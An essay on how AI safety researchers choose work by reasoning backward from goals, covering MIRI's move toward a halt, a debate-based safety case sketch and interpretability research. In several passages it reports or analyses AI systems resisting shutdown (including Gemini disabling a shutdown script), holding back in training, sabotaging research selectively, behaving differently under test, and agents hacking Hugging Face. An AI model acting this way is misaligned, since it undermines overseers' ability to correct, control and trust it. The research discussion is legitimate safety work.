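People who must write a theory of impact may write one for a project they have already chosen. The researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand calls this fake backchaining. In its simplest form, someone thinks of an action, reasons forward to a good outcome, and then presents the chain in reverse as if they had started from the outcome.

In a subtler form, the person works backwards but avoids looking at the weak step. Van Nostrand's example is someone without a car who wants ice cream. They need to have it at home, so they plan to drive to the shop, then carry on to the next step as if they owned a car. An honest planner notices the problem and orders a delivery instead. Japanese officers who stopped their war games when the fleet began to lose were avoiding the weak step in a similar way.

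Van Nostrand suggests watching how people react to criticism. Someone who is honest but bad at planning will be delighted to hear of an easier way to reach the goal, while someone who is only pretending to pursue it will get angry, stop paying attention, or agree politely and change nothing. She concedes that the last reaction is hard to interpret, because the advice may have been terrible.

For original, independent work, she ranks genuine backchaining first, curiosity or intuition without a plan second, and fake backchaining last. Curious people pick up information that can improve a later plan, whereas people with a fake plan resist changing it. She also thinks most attempts to move people from curiosity to genuine backchaining push them into the fake kind. She gives her own planned review of stimulant research as an example of honest forward reasoning. Somebody had suggested it, and her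 reasoning went only as far as the idea that it could make people who work on existential risk more effective.

This is a problem for funders who ask every applicant for a theory of impact, since they reward a convincing chain whether or not it influenced the choice of project. A chain written afterwards can still be correct. A vaccine prevents just as many deaths if its inventor was only curious about the virus. But the chain is not evidence that the applicant considered alternatives. A funder could ask which projects the applicant rejected, and what result would make them abandon this one. Applicants can invent these answers too, though a rejected project is harder to make up.

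## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from formal theory to a call for a halt

A funder who wants to know whether someone really plans backwards from a goal can look at the plans they have abandoned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published several such plans. It has tried for more than 20 years to stop smarter-than-human AI from causing human extinction, but has repeatedly changed its view of what has to happen first.

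Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, according to MIRI's own history. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, so anyone who wanted a good future should want such a system soon. Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was false, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values people want it to have. The founders still wanted a good long-term future, but correcting one premise had reversed their view of how to pursue it.

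### Problems that faster computers would not solve

From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained that the institute chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power or wanted the AI to pursue only a very simple goal.

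Backward induction would play chess perfectly on a large enough computer, so chess programmers know what they are trying to compute and only have to find a faster way to do it. Nobody could write a safe, smarter-than-human AI even for a computer larger than the universe. The institute concluded that people were confused about the problem itself and that faster chips would not help. It chose problems that more computing power would not solve, that mathematicians could already work on, and that few others were studying.

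One of them concerns a shutdown button. A chain from the institute's goal to this problem might go as follows:

1. Humanity survives smarter-than-human AI only if the AI does what people want.
2. Programmers will make mistakes when they describe what they want, so people need to be able to switch the system off.
3. A system that can foresee the switch must have no reason to interfere with it.
4. Somebody therefore has to find a goal that gives it no such reason, and a mathematician can start with a system that only wants to make paperclips.

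Soares and his colleagues found that even this simple case was difficult. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes three ways to fail, and made-up scores can illustrate two of them. If a system expects 100 points for continuing to work but only 50 for being shut down, it will stop people from pressing the button. If it expects 150 for being shut down, it will misbehave until they press it.

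The system can still have a reason to provoke a shutdown when the value is set at exactly 100, which seems to make it indifferent. Suppose it can take a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 points and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 50 points on average, so a system without a button would refuse it. A system with a button can take the gamble and, if it loses, provoke people into shutting it down for 100 points. This raises the average to 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140 points, so it gambles. More computing power would only make it better at protecting the button or at provoking people.

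In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein set out a wider list of problems, including how a system should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical statements it has not proved, and how people could specify values for it.

Critics objected that assuming unlimited computing power might make safety harder, not simpler. A slow system with limited abilities may never find a way to protect its button, so the assumption could be partly responsible for the problem. Another critic pointed out that such a theory is useless until it is nearly complete, and expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years. The chain above also leaves out the need for a company to build AI that the theory applies to. Companies went on to train systems on large amounts of data, and nobody writes out the goals of such a system as a list of scores.

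### A research line that "largely failed"

In 2017 the institute's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon, and they added a second line of research that involved more engineering. They kept most of it secret. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes the part that Soares had been most excited about, an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that companies use to train modern AI. If nobody can align systems trained that way, somebody has to have another way to build AI ready before the usual method produces something dangerous.

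At the end of 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. It was still hiring, and expected to have 20 researchers by February. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. One reason was that they thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Soares did not know whether they had carried out the research badly, whether the subject was too difficult, or whether the theory was wrong.

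This verdict did not apply to the older mathematical research, which continued, and some staff still hoped to rescue the newer work. The leaders were just as pessimistic about most other groups' methods, so they did not switch to those.

Four years is a short trial for basic research, which in the TRACES study usually came more than ten years before the innovation it led to. A funder with no deadline might have continued, but the institute had worked back from a danger it expected fairly soon, which gave it a reason to stop. The institute could not say what had gone wrong, so it learned less from stopping than it might have, and its secrecy kept outsiders from finding out.

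### Three premises that changed

The institute spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. In January 2024 it published a new strategy that put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main aim was now to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

| Premise | Mid-2010s | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When smarter-than-human AI arrives | No strong claim | In a 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years |
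| How hard alignment is | Hard, but mathematicians can make useful progress now | Nowhere near solved |
| What governments can do | Important, but left to others | Unlikely to succeed, but likelier than any other plan |

In *Malo Bourgon Statement*, written for a US Senate forum, the institute's chief executive said that alignment might take several generations of research. That much research would not fit into nine years, so on these premises somebody has to create more time.

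The change in the third row came from the public reaction to ChatGPT and to the institute's own warnings. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium was the most-visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week in 2023, and politicians were more receptive than the institute had expected. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that the institute was better at research than at public campaigning. She thought influencing decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

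The institute then set up a technical governance team. In May 2025 the team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compared several futures, including a US national project to build advanced AI, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The team preferred an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while letting people keep using today's AI.

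On its home page in 2026, MIRI states that human survival depends on a moratorium that countries coordinate and enforce together for as long as necessary. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

### The chain to a halt

These documents contain most of a backward chain, though the institute has not set it out in this form.

| To get this | This must come first | Main weakness |
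|---|---|---|
| AI does not cause extinction | Nobody builds superintelligence until people can align it | Many experts think extinction is much less likely than the institute does |
| Nobody builds it | A treaty among the countries that could | Some countries may stay out |
| The treaty holds | Governments can verify where AI chips are and what they are doing | Hidden projects, and algorithms that need fewer chips |
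| Governments sign | Leaders, above all in the United States and China, prefer a halt to a race | Least supported step |
| Leaders prefer a halt | Voters and advisers take the danger seriously | They may settle for weaker measures |
| Voters and advisers take it seriously | Books, interviews and briefings | Other events may matter more |

Verification is uncertain, but engineers can work on it now. In 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published work on detecting secret training runs spread across many sites, and on limiting the connections between chips so that nobody can use the chips for training.

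Better algorithms are a harder problem. Suppose a treaty limits training to a ten-thousandth of the computation that a dangerous system would need today. If better algorithms cut that amount by two-thirds each year, the limit works for about eight years. In December 2025 the governance team suggested that the amount may be falling by a factor of 60 a year, in which case the limit would last just over two years. That estimate is for matching existing systems, so progress towards a system that nobody has built yet would probably be slower. Still, the estimate is a good reason for a treaty to restrict research as well as training.

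The step from public concern to government decisions has the least evidence. Members of the US Congress told the institute that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI (2025) acknowledged that it "remains to be seen" how much this will lead to action. MIRI has also collected Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance, though a government willing to talk may not agree to a halt. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

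### What moved politicians in 2026

Common Dreams was reporting on a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the next day. The bill would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which is close to what the institute wants from one country. But the institute's arguments may not have been the main reason for the bill.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed why the hack got the public's attention when years of talk about extinction had not, and thought that public anger about data centres had added to the effect. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies could destroy humanity. The economist Noah Smith, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, could not say why this resignation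 attracted so much more attention than several similar ones, but suggested the hack and a recent mathematical result by AI as possible reasons.

Events also affected when Congress acted on asteroids, but its requests drew on earlier research. The institute may have had a similar role here. Its supporters were calling for a ban on superintelligence before most politicians had heard the word, and Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show as concern was growing.

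The institute is wary of relying on such events. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, so they may draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build a defence.

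The response in 2026 was better than that, but it fell short of a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. In July, employees of the leading companies had signed an open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for the groundwork to slow AI later, not an immediate slowdown.

In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith said that Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policy enacted was "nil". He blamed a habit of talking to officials as if they were members of an internet forum. When potential donors asked how to judge the institute's impact, a staff member replied in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that its past was a poor guide because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. The reply was honest, but it gives donors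 little to judge by except the causal chain itself.

### Early or late?

The institute gave up its 2017 research line fairly early. It was much slower to change its wider strategy, as technical work on alignment remained its main hope for most of the period from 2003 to 2023. In both cases, it recognized the problem because of slow results and the surprise of ChatGPT, not through backward reasoning. Having a goal and a deadline then helped it decide how to respond.

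*MIRI's Approach* described global coordination as an important task that the institute did not focus on. This was reasonable in 2015, when a campaign for a treaty could not have pointed to a system like ChatGPT. But methods for verifying a treaty take years to develop, and someone could have started on them before there was any political interest. Critics of long backward chains warn that planners settle on one route too soon. In this case, the institute neglected coordination and now needs those verification methods.

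### How much depends on the premises

Several critics think the conclusion follows only because the institute's premises are so extreme. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers hardly any empirical evidence. Defenders reply that an argument about a future system can be sound before that system exists, and that sceptics dismiss experiments on today's models as artificial.

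The institute also points out that many experts share its concern. Aaron Scher, who works there, said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher in one survey gave about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. That is a frightening figure, but the institute goes much further and considers extinction the most likely outcome.

The difference affects tactics. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He objects to people who urge safety-minded companies to stop and employees to resign even if their competitors carry on, because this leaves fewer careful people in charge if the race continues. In a made-up example, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is a global halt, and such a campaign raises the chance of a halt from 10% to 15% but cuts the chance of surviving without one by a quarter.

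| Chance of surviving without a halt | Overall chance, no campaign | Overall chance, with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, falling to 30% | 45% | 39% |
| 2%, falling to 1.5% | 11% | 15% |

The same campaign does harm in the first row and good in the second. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz argues that anyone building something that might kill everybody should stop, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports the claim about resigning, at least as a way to get attention.

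A person can reject the institute's premises and still want AI to slow down. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, with development spread over perhaps a decade. The institute's more extreme premise is needed mainly to justify a complete, indefinite halt.

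### Is a halt achievable?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty between the United States and China will not happen if things continue as they are. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

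The institute's governance team has published replies to the objections that countries would cheat or refuse to join, and has compared its proposed agreement to a defensive military alliance. The institute gave a more basic reply in its 2024 strategy, which was that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity but the alternatives seemed even less likely to. This answers the objections only for people who agree that alignment will not be solved in time. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and, in a remark that TVW quotes, calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger. On his view, a treaty that gave governments control over AI chips could make matters worse.

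The Harrises instead expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to push the American and Chinese presidents into a direct deal, without a treaty, and they want tools for enforcing it to be ready by then. Their plan replaces the institute's least supported step with a catastrophe, but it still depends on verification, so work on verification would be useful under either plan.

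## Safety cases: deriving research tasks from the claim that a system is safe

MIRI's leaders began calling for a halt to AI development because they doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. Other researchers are still working on alignment, and some choose their problems by reasoning back from the claim that a particular AI system is safe. They ask what a developer would have to show to justify that claim, then work on the parts that nobody can show yet.

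The full argument for such a claim is a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and the managers of tall buildings have since taken it up. Regulators who rely on safety cases set a goal and leave companies to argue that they have met it. For example, a railway might claim that passengers can always escape from a burning train in a certain tunnel. It would need test results showing that the doors open without power, that the walkway is wide enough and that fans keep the smoke away. If it moved the trains to a tunnel without a walkway, it would need a new safety case.

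The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that nobody could yet write a full safety case for AI systems much more advanced than existing ones. Its researchers instead write sketches, which set out the argument a developer might make one day, including the parts that nobody can support yet.

### How debate is supposed to work

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on debate, one of the remedies Christiano proposed for when people can no longer judge an AI system's work. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Lying should be a losing strategy because the opponent is equally capable and gains by exposing the lie.

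The judge in a debate doesn't have to understand the whole question. Suppose an answer rests on three claims, each of those rests on three more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level then has 59,049 claims, too many for anyone to check. The two sides follow a single path down, arguing at each level over the claim most likely to be wrong, and the judge decides only the simple claim at the end. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which one game between strong players is evidence about who is better, even though it follows only one of a vast number of possible sequences of moves.

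A dishonest debater can get around this with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find. It might break a false answer into 1,000 small claims, one of them wrong. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but not which claim is wrong. In the newer prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. As a rough example, if it gives every claim 99.9%, and the claims are independent and must all be true, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance of being right.

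The new format has a weakness. In the same example, raising each probability by a tenth of a percentage point would raise the 37% to 100%. The format therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. When a question is unstable, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it has not done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

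### The claim and its parts

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman system for its own research. One copy of the system answers questions from staff and cannot run code. Another works alone in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Most of the sketch is about the copy in the data centre, which might sabotage the research by faking results.

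The top claim is that this system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. It rests on four others.

| Claim | Main support proposed | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | More training brings little further improvement | The system may be holding back |
| A system that debates this well is wrong in only a small share of cases | Mathematical proofs and trial debates | Human judges may make systematic mistakes, and stability may fail |
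| That share stays small once the system is in use | The company keeps training it by debate | The company has to retrain often enough |
| So few errors cannot cause serious harm in this setting | The isolated data centre and the resets | The system may choose when to make its errors |

The claim about training has the largest gap. A system learns from rewards only by trying things, so if it never uses a certain good counterargument, perhaps to hide it from people, training cannot reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, a developer would need evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get such evidence reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

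They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence empty. The box for stability is also empty. There is at least a plan for testing the quality of the human judges. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they know the right answers, and measure how often the judges get them wrong. But judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on questions where nobody can check the answer.

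The claim about harm depends on how bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, that 1% of its actions are bad on average, and that it needs 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper without anyone noticing. If the bad actions are independent accidents, a run will contain 30 or more about once in five million runs. But a scheming system could take no bad actions in two-thirds of its runs and exactly 30 in each of the others, and still average 1%. The developer therefore has to limit the number of bad actions in each run as well as the average. Continued training is meant to do this, and the resets are meant to stop the system from spreading one act of sabotage over several runs.

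Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### From gaps to grants

In its research agenda, UK AISI describes its alignment team's plan to break proposals such as debate into safety case sketches, then look for people outside the field, such as mathematicians and economists, who could fill the gaps. The questions in the table come from the agenda and from *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's call for funding applications.

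| Gap in the sketch | Question for researchers |
|---|---|
| Systems may hold back in training | What happens if you train a model to do this on purpose, then try to catch it? |
| Training may settle in the wrong place | Can learning theory detect that a model has got stuck? |
| Judges may make systematic mistakes | Can a debate rule block questions that exploit their biases? |
| The remaining errors may be harmful | Can anyone restrict what a system is able to do in those cases? |
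| In some settings one error is too many | Can debate check actions before the system takes them? |

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million to fund such work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and that its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it awarded its first 60 grants. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and then helped the applicants refine their theories of change. Because the applicants had already chosen their projects, some of these theories could be fake backchaining.

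The grants cover much more than debate. Physicists at Stanford are developing a training method whose end point is easier to predict, which is relevant to the claim about training. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying incentives for AI systems and what the systems should remember or forget, work that has no obvious place in the sketch. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen received a two-year grant to study whether models can tell when somebody is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invited proposals on problems outside its list, so the fund relied only partly on backchaining.

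Researchers have made progress on two of the gaps. The institute published work on prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to hold back, and the models resisted later training on some biology and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. This makes exploration hacking more than a theoretical worry, though these models did it because they were trained to. Most of the 60 projects have been running for less than a year, and the one in Tübingen runs until about 2028.

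The institute had expected to take new applications for the programme in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. In June, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four people who wrote the sketch, announced that they were starting a non-profit called Resolution with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Its founders describe their research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution soon raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, several times the budget of the Alignment Project.

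### Breaking a story of disaster

Mark Xu recommends the opposite route in *Defusing AGI Danger*, using the example of a bomb about to go off near some people. Someone planning backwards from "nobody gets hurt" might decide to defuse it, realise they don't know how, and look for a bomb disposal class they have no time to take. Xu suggests asking why the bomb would hurt anyone. A timer reaches zero, current flows to the explosive, the casing breaks into pieces, and the pieces hit people standing nearby with nothing in the way. Each step is a possible point to intervene, and moving the people takes no knowledge of bombs.

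For AI, Xu starts from an argument by Richard Ngo that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that the systems will pursue large, long-term goals of their own, that those goals will differ from what people want, and that the systems will therefore end up in control. Xu looks for the steps that are easiest to make false. He sets aside the first and last because companies have strong economic reasons to build such systems and release them widely, and he breaks the middle two into six research questions. These include how to stop a system's goals from growing in scope and whether any simple goal would be safe. Debate is also relevant here, since winning a debate might be such a goal.

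Xu thought attempts to prevent the creation of such systems were extremely unlikely to succeed, but MIRI now works almost entirely on them. Two people can therefore accept the same story but try to prevent different steps in it.

### Every premise, or any one step

A safety case fails if any of its premises is false. If the four claims in the debate sketch each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 66%. The other 34% would be the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of disaster, because the system could still be safe. For example, a model that could have held back in training may never have done so.

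A story of disaster also needs all of its steps to happen, so preventing any one of them blocks it. But disaster could still happen through other stories. Suppose one story has a 20% chance of coming true and all the others together have a 2% chance. If the two are independent, the total risk is about 22%, and blocking the main story cuts it to 2%. Now suppose there are 20 independent stories with a 1.2% chance each. The total risk is almost the same, but blocking one story lowers it by only about one percentage point.

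Xu makes a similar point with a 1,000-line computer program. If a programmer checks the first ten lines and finds no bug, you should be only slightly more confident in the program. Anyone who expects AI to go wrong by default should therefore prefer to build a positive case for safety, while anyone who expects it to go well unless something specific happens should prefer to look for that thing and stop it.

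A commenter who leaned towards the pessimistic view still wanted the field to do some of both. Suppose you are 80% sure that safety cases are the more useful approach, and the value of work on either is proportional to the logarithm of the hours spent on it. If x is the share of time you give to safety cases, you should maximise

0.8 × log(x) + 0.2 × log(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.8, the same as your confidence. Xu replied that if you have to guess a series of random digits, 80% of which are ones, you do best by guessing "one" every time. The formula assumes steeply diminishing returns, and it could never tell you to drop an approach, because the logarithm of zero hours is minus infinity. Xu accepted something close to an 80/20 split over the long run, since early work on one approach may change your mind about the other.

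The debate sketch's claim about harm combines the two routes. Buhl and colleagues reason that a system in a sealed data centre can affect the world only by escaping or through what it sends out, which could be false research or malicious code. That gives three disaster stories: escape, false research and malicious code. Because the data centre is sealed, there is some reason to think this list is complete. They work through only the false research story. Blocking all three would establish the claim, but blocking stories about AI in general would not, because nobody has a complete list of those.

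### What a finished argument can leave out

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had finished a safety case for it the year before. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI could have the same problem.

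Critics object that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished system is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its design, and the lack of a crash in testing is only part of the evidence. Safety engineers also list hazards before anyone has an argument to defend. The debate sketch avoids some of this criticism because much of the sketch is about training. But it includes two claims that the researchers have thought of everything that matters, one about errors in judging debates and one about routes to harm. The proposed evidence is that experts will have looked hard for anything missing, but Project Hindsight found that planners are poor at identifying what is missing.

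One reply is that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Buhl and colleagues labelled their hunch as a hunch, and anyone who knows of another way for training to go wrong can point to where the argument leaves it out. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

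Splitting the argument into parts can also hide how they affect one another, much as critics of direct causal analysis say about complex systems. In the sketch, for example, an older format called cross-examination stops a debater from using a word in different senses in different claims. Prover-estimator debate is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, but it lacks that protection and also requires stability, so using it to fill one gap opens two more. The claims also depend on each other. Making a system explore every way to earn rewards helps only if the judges reward the right things. If they don't, the system will get better at exploiting their mistakes.

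In its agenda, UK AISI said most of the open questions were modular, meaning that people could work on them separately without knowing the whole sketch. A year later, the founders of Resolution gave interaction between research areas as a main reason for putting them in one organisation. They argued that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, there will be few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. They also warned that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the outcomes that are safe in theory. The two positions are compatible, because someone can prove a theorem alone even if it takes a larger group to see which theorem is needed. RESI, a new institute led partly by cryptographers, plans to study whether safety guarantees still hold when people combine the parts into a larger system.

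Finally, a gap in an argument may not be the most useful thing to study. Suppose a sketch has five gaps, each with an independent 30% chance that somebody will fill it. The chance that the argument is completed is about 0.2%, and filling one gap for certain raises it only to about 0.8%. A company would then still have to use the method. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also covers only settings in which a few errors do little damage, and they doubt that the most dangerous systems will be in such settings. They hope that companies could use an earlier system, under these precautions, to do the alignment research that later systems will need.

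The calculation leaves out any use the research has outside the sketch. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of the questions were worth answering anyway. Exploration hacking, for instance, could undermine any training by reward, whether or not it involves debate. A member of the team agreed that some of the results should be useful without debate, and said that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the alignment problem. The backward chain therefore changed at least one researcher's priorities, which is some evidence that the team had not simply written it to fit work already under way.

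## Interpretability: choosing work by its use, or by curiosity

A developer who relied on debate would need to know whether a system was holding back during training. The system's behaviour alone might never reveal this, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might. Anthropic hopes to use it to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is actually doing. The most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a model's whole mechanism.

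Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why interpretability seems possible. Companies grow models through training instead of designing them, so nobody knows how a finished one works. But anyone with the model on a computer can see every simulated neuron and connection, and which neurons fire when it answers a question.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Within two years, both their teams had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work with more immediate uses. Their critics think choosing research this way will prevent the most important discoveries.

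### Twenty reasons to look inside

In 2022 Nanda published a list of about 20 theories of impact for interpretability. For example, auditors could use it to check a model for deception before its release. People who rate a model's answers could also look at how it reached them, and reward honest reasoning. Regulators would have something specific to require. Scientists might extract what a model had learned about biology without letting it act in the world. Other entries were less concrete, such as making AI developers more interested in understanding AI.

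These routes are less independent than their number suggests, because nearly all of them need a method that accurately explains a large model. If nobody finds one, all the routes that need it will fail.

In August 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against almost every proposed way interpretability could reduce AI risk. He argued that interpretability was a poor way to predict what future systems would do, and that detecting deception from a model's internals was out of reach. He thought a simpler method would work better for most practical purposes. He also worried that partial success would give people a false sense of control, and that too many new safety researchers were choosing the subject.

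Hendrycks had been sceptical of interpretability for longer, and left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. But Critch had rated it highly in 2020. There was little evidence to settle the disagreement, because researchers had hardly begun to try interpretability tools on practical problems in large models.

### A dictionary of concepts

Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers called activations, which record how strongly each neuron is firing. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept. According to Astral Codex Ten, they then decided that models use combinations of neurons instead. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together might mean "chair". Combinations could represent many more concepts than single neurons, since 10,000 neurons can form about 50 million pairs.

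A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of combinations of activations. It represents each list of activations with a few dictionary entries, then rebuilds the list from them. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the entries have captured most of the information in it. A researcher names each entry after looking at the texts that activate it.

Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this method, hoping it would make any activation readable. The team measured progress by how accurately the dictionaries rebuilt the activations for a given number of entries, and the scores improved. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues published in December 2025, the team learned little in the first six months about whether the method would do what they wanted.

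Nobody could say how much a better score mattered. Suppose one dictionary preserves 90% of a model's performance and a newer one preserves 95%. The missing 5% might be noise, or it might include whatever the model does when it lies. The team had some reason to worry, because larger dictionaries kept capturing real concepts that smaller ones had missed.

The researchers learned more once they tested the dictionaries on tasks and compared them with simpler tools, such as linear probes. A linear probe averages the activations for a concept and checks how closely new activations match that average.

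| Job | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classify text unlike the training examples | Mostly no better than simple probes |
| Make a model forget something | Poorly |
| Suppress a model's awareness of being tested | No better than a much simpler method |
| Find things nobody was looking for | Well: for example, signs of which people and places a model knows facts about |

According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the dictionaries are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on, but perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. Segerie's prediction about simpler methods was therefore right for three of the four jobs in the table. The team cut back its work on the method because the results did not justify the effort the field was putting in.

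### From a distant goal to a task for this month

The DeepMind team now chooses many of its projects by working backwards in three steps.

1. Researchers start with a theory of change for helping advanced AI go well. For example, people will need to measure how well aligned future models are.
2. They pick an intermediate goal on that path, which the team calls a North Star. Here it is to stop models from acting differently when somebody is testing them.
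3. They find a proxy task, something they can try on today's models with a clear result. Here they take a current model that behaves better when it notices a test, and try to suppress the effect.

They also ask whether the problem suits their skills. A team used to working with activations might leave a problem to others if better training data would solve it.

A researcher can check a proxy task by imagining success at it. If success wouldn't make them more confident of reaching the North Star, they need another task. Better reconstruction scores failed this check. Even a good proxy can go wrong if people optimise it too hard. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model has written "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without first writing this.

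Instead of a benchmark, the task can be to predict how a change will affect a model and then test the prediction. The DeepMind team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, the model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They predicted that a clearer instruction would fix this, and once the prompt gave the shutdown priority, Gemini always complied.

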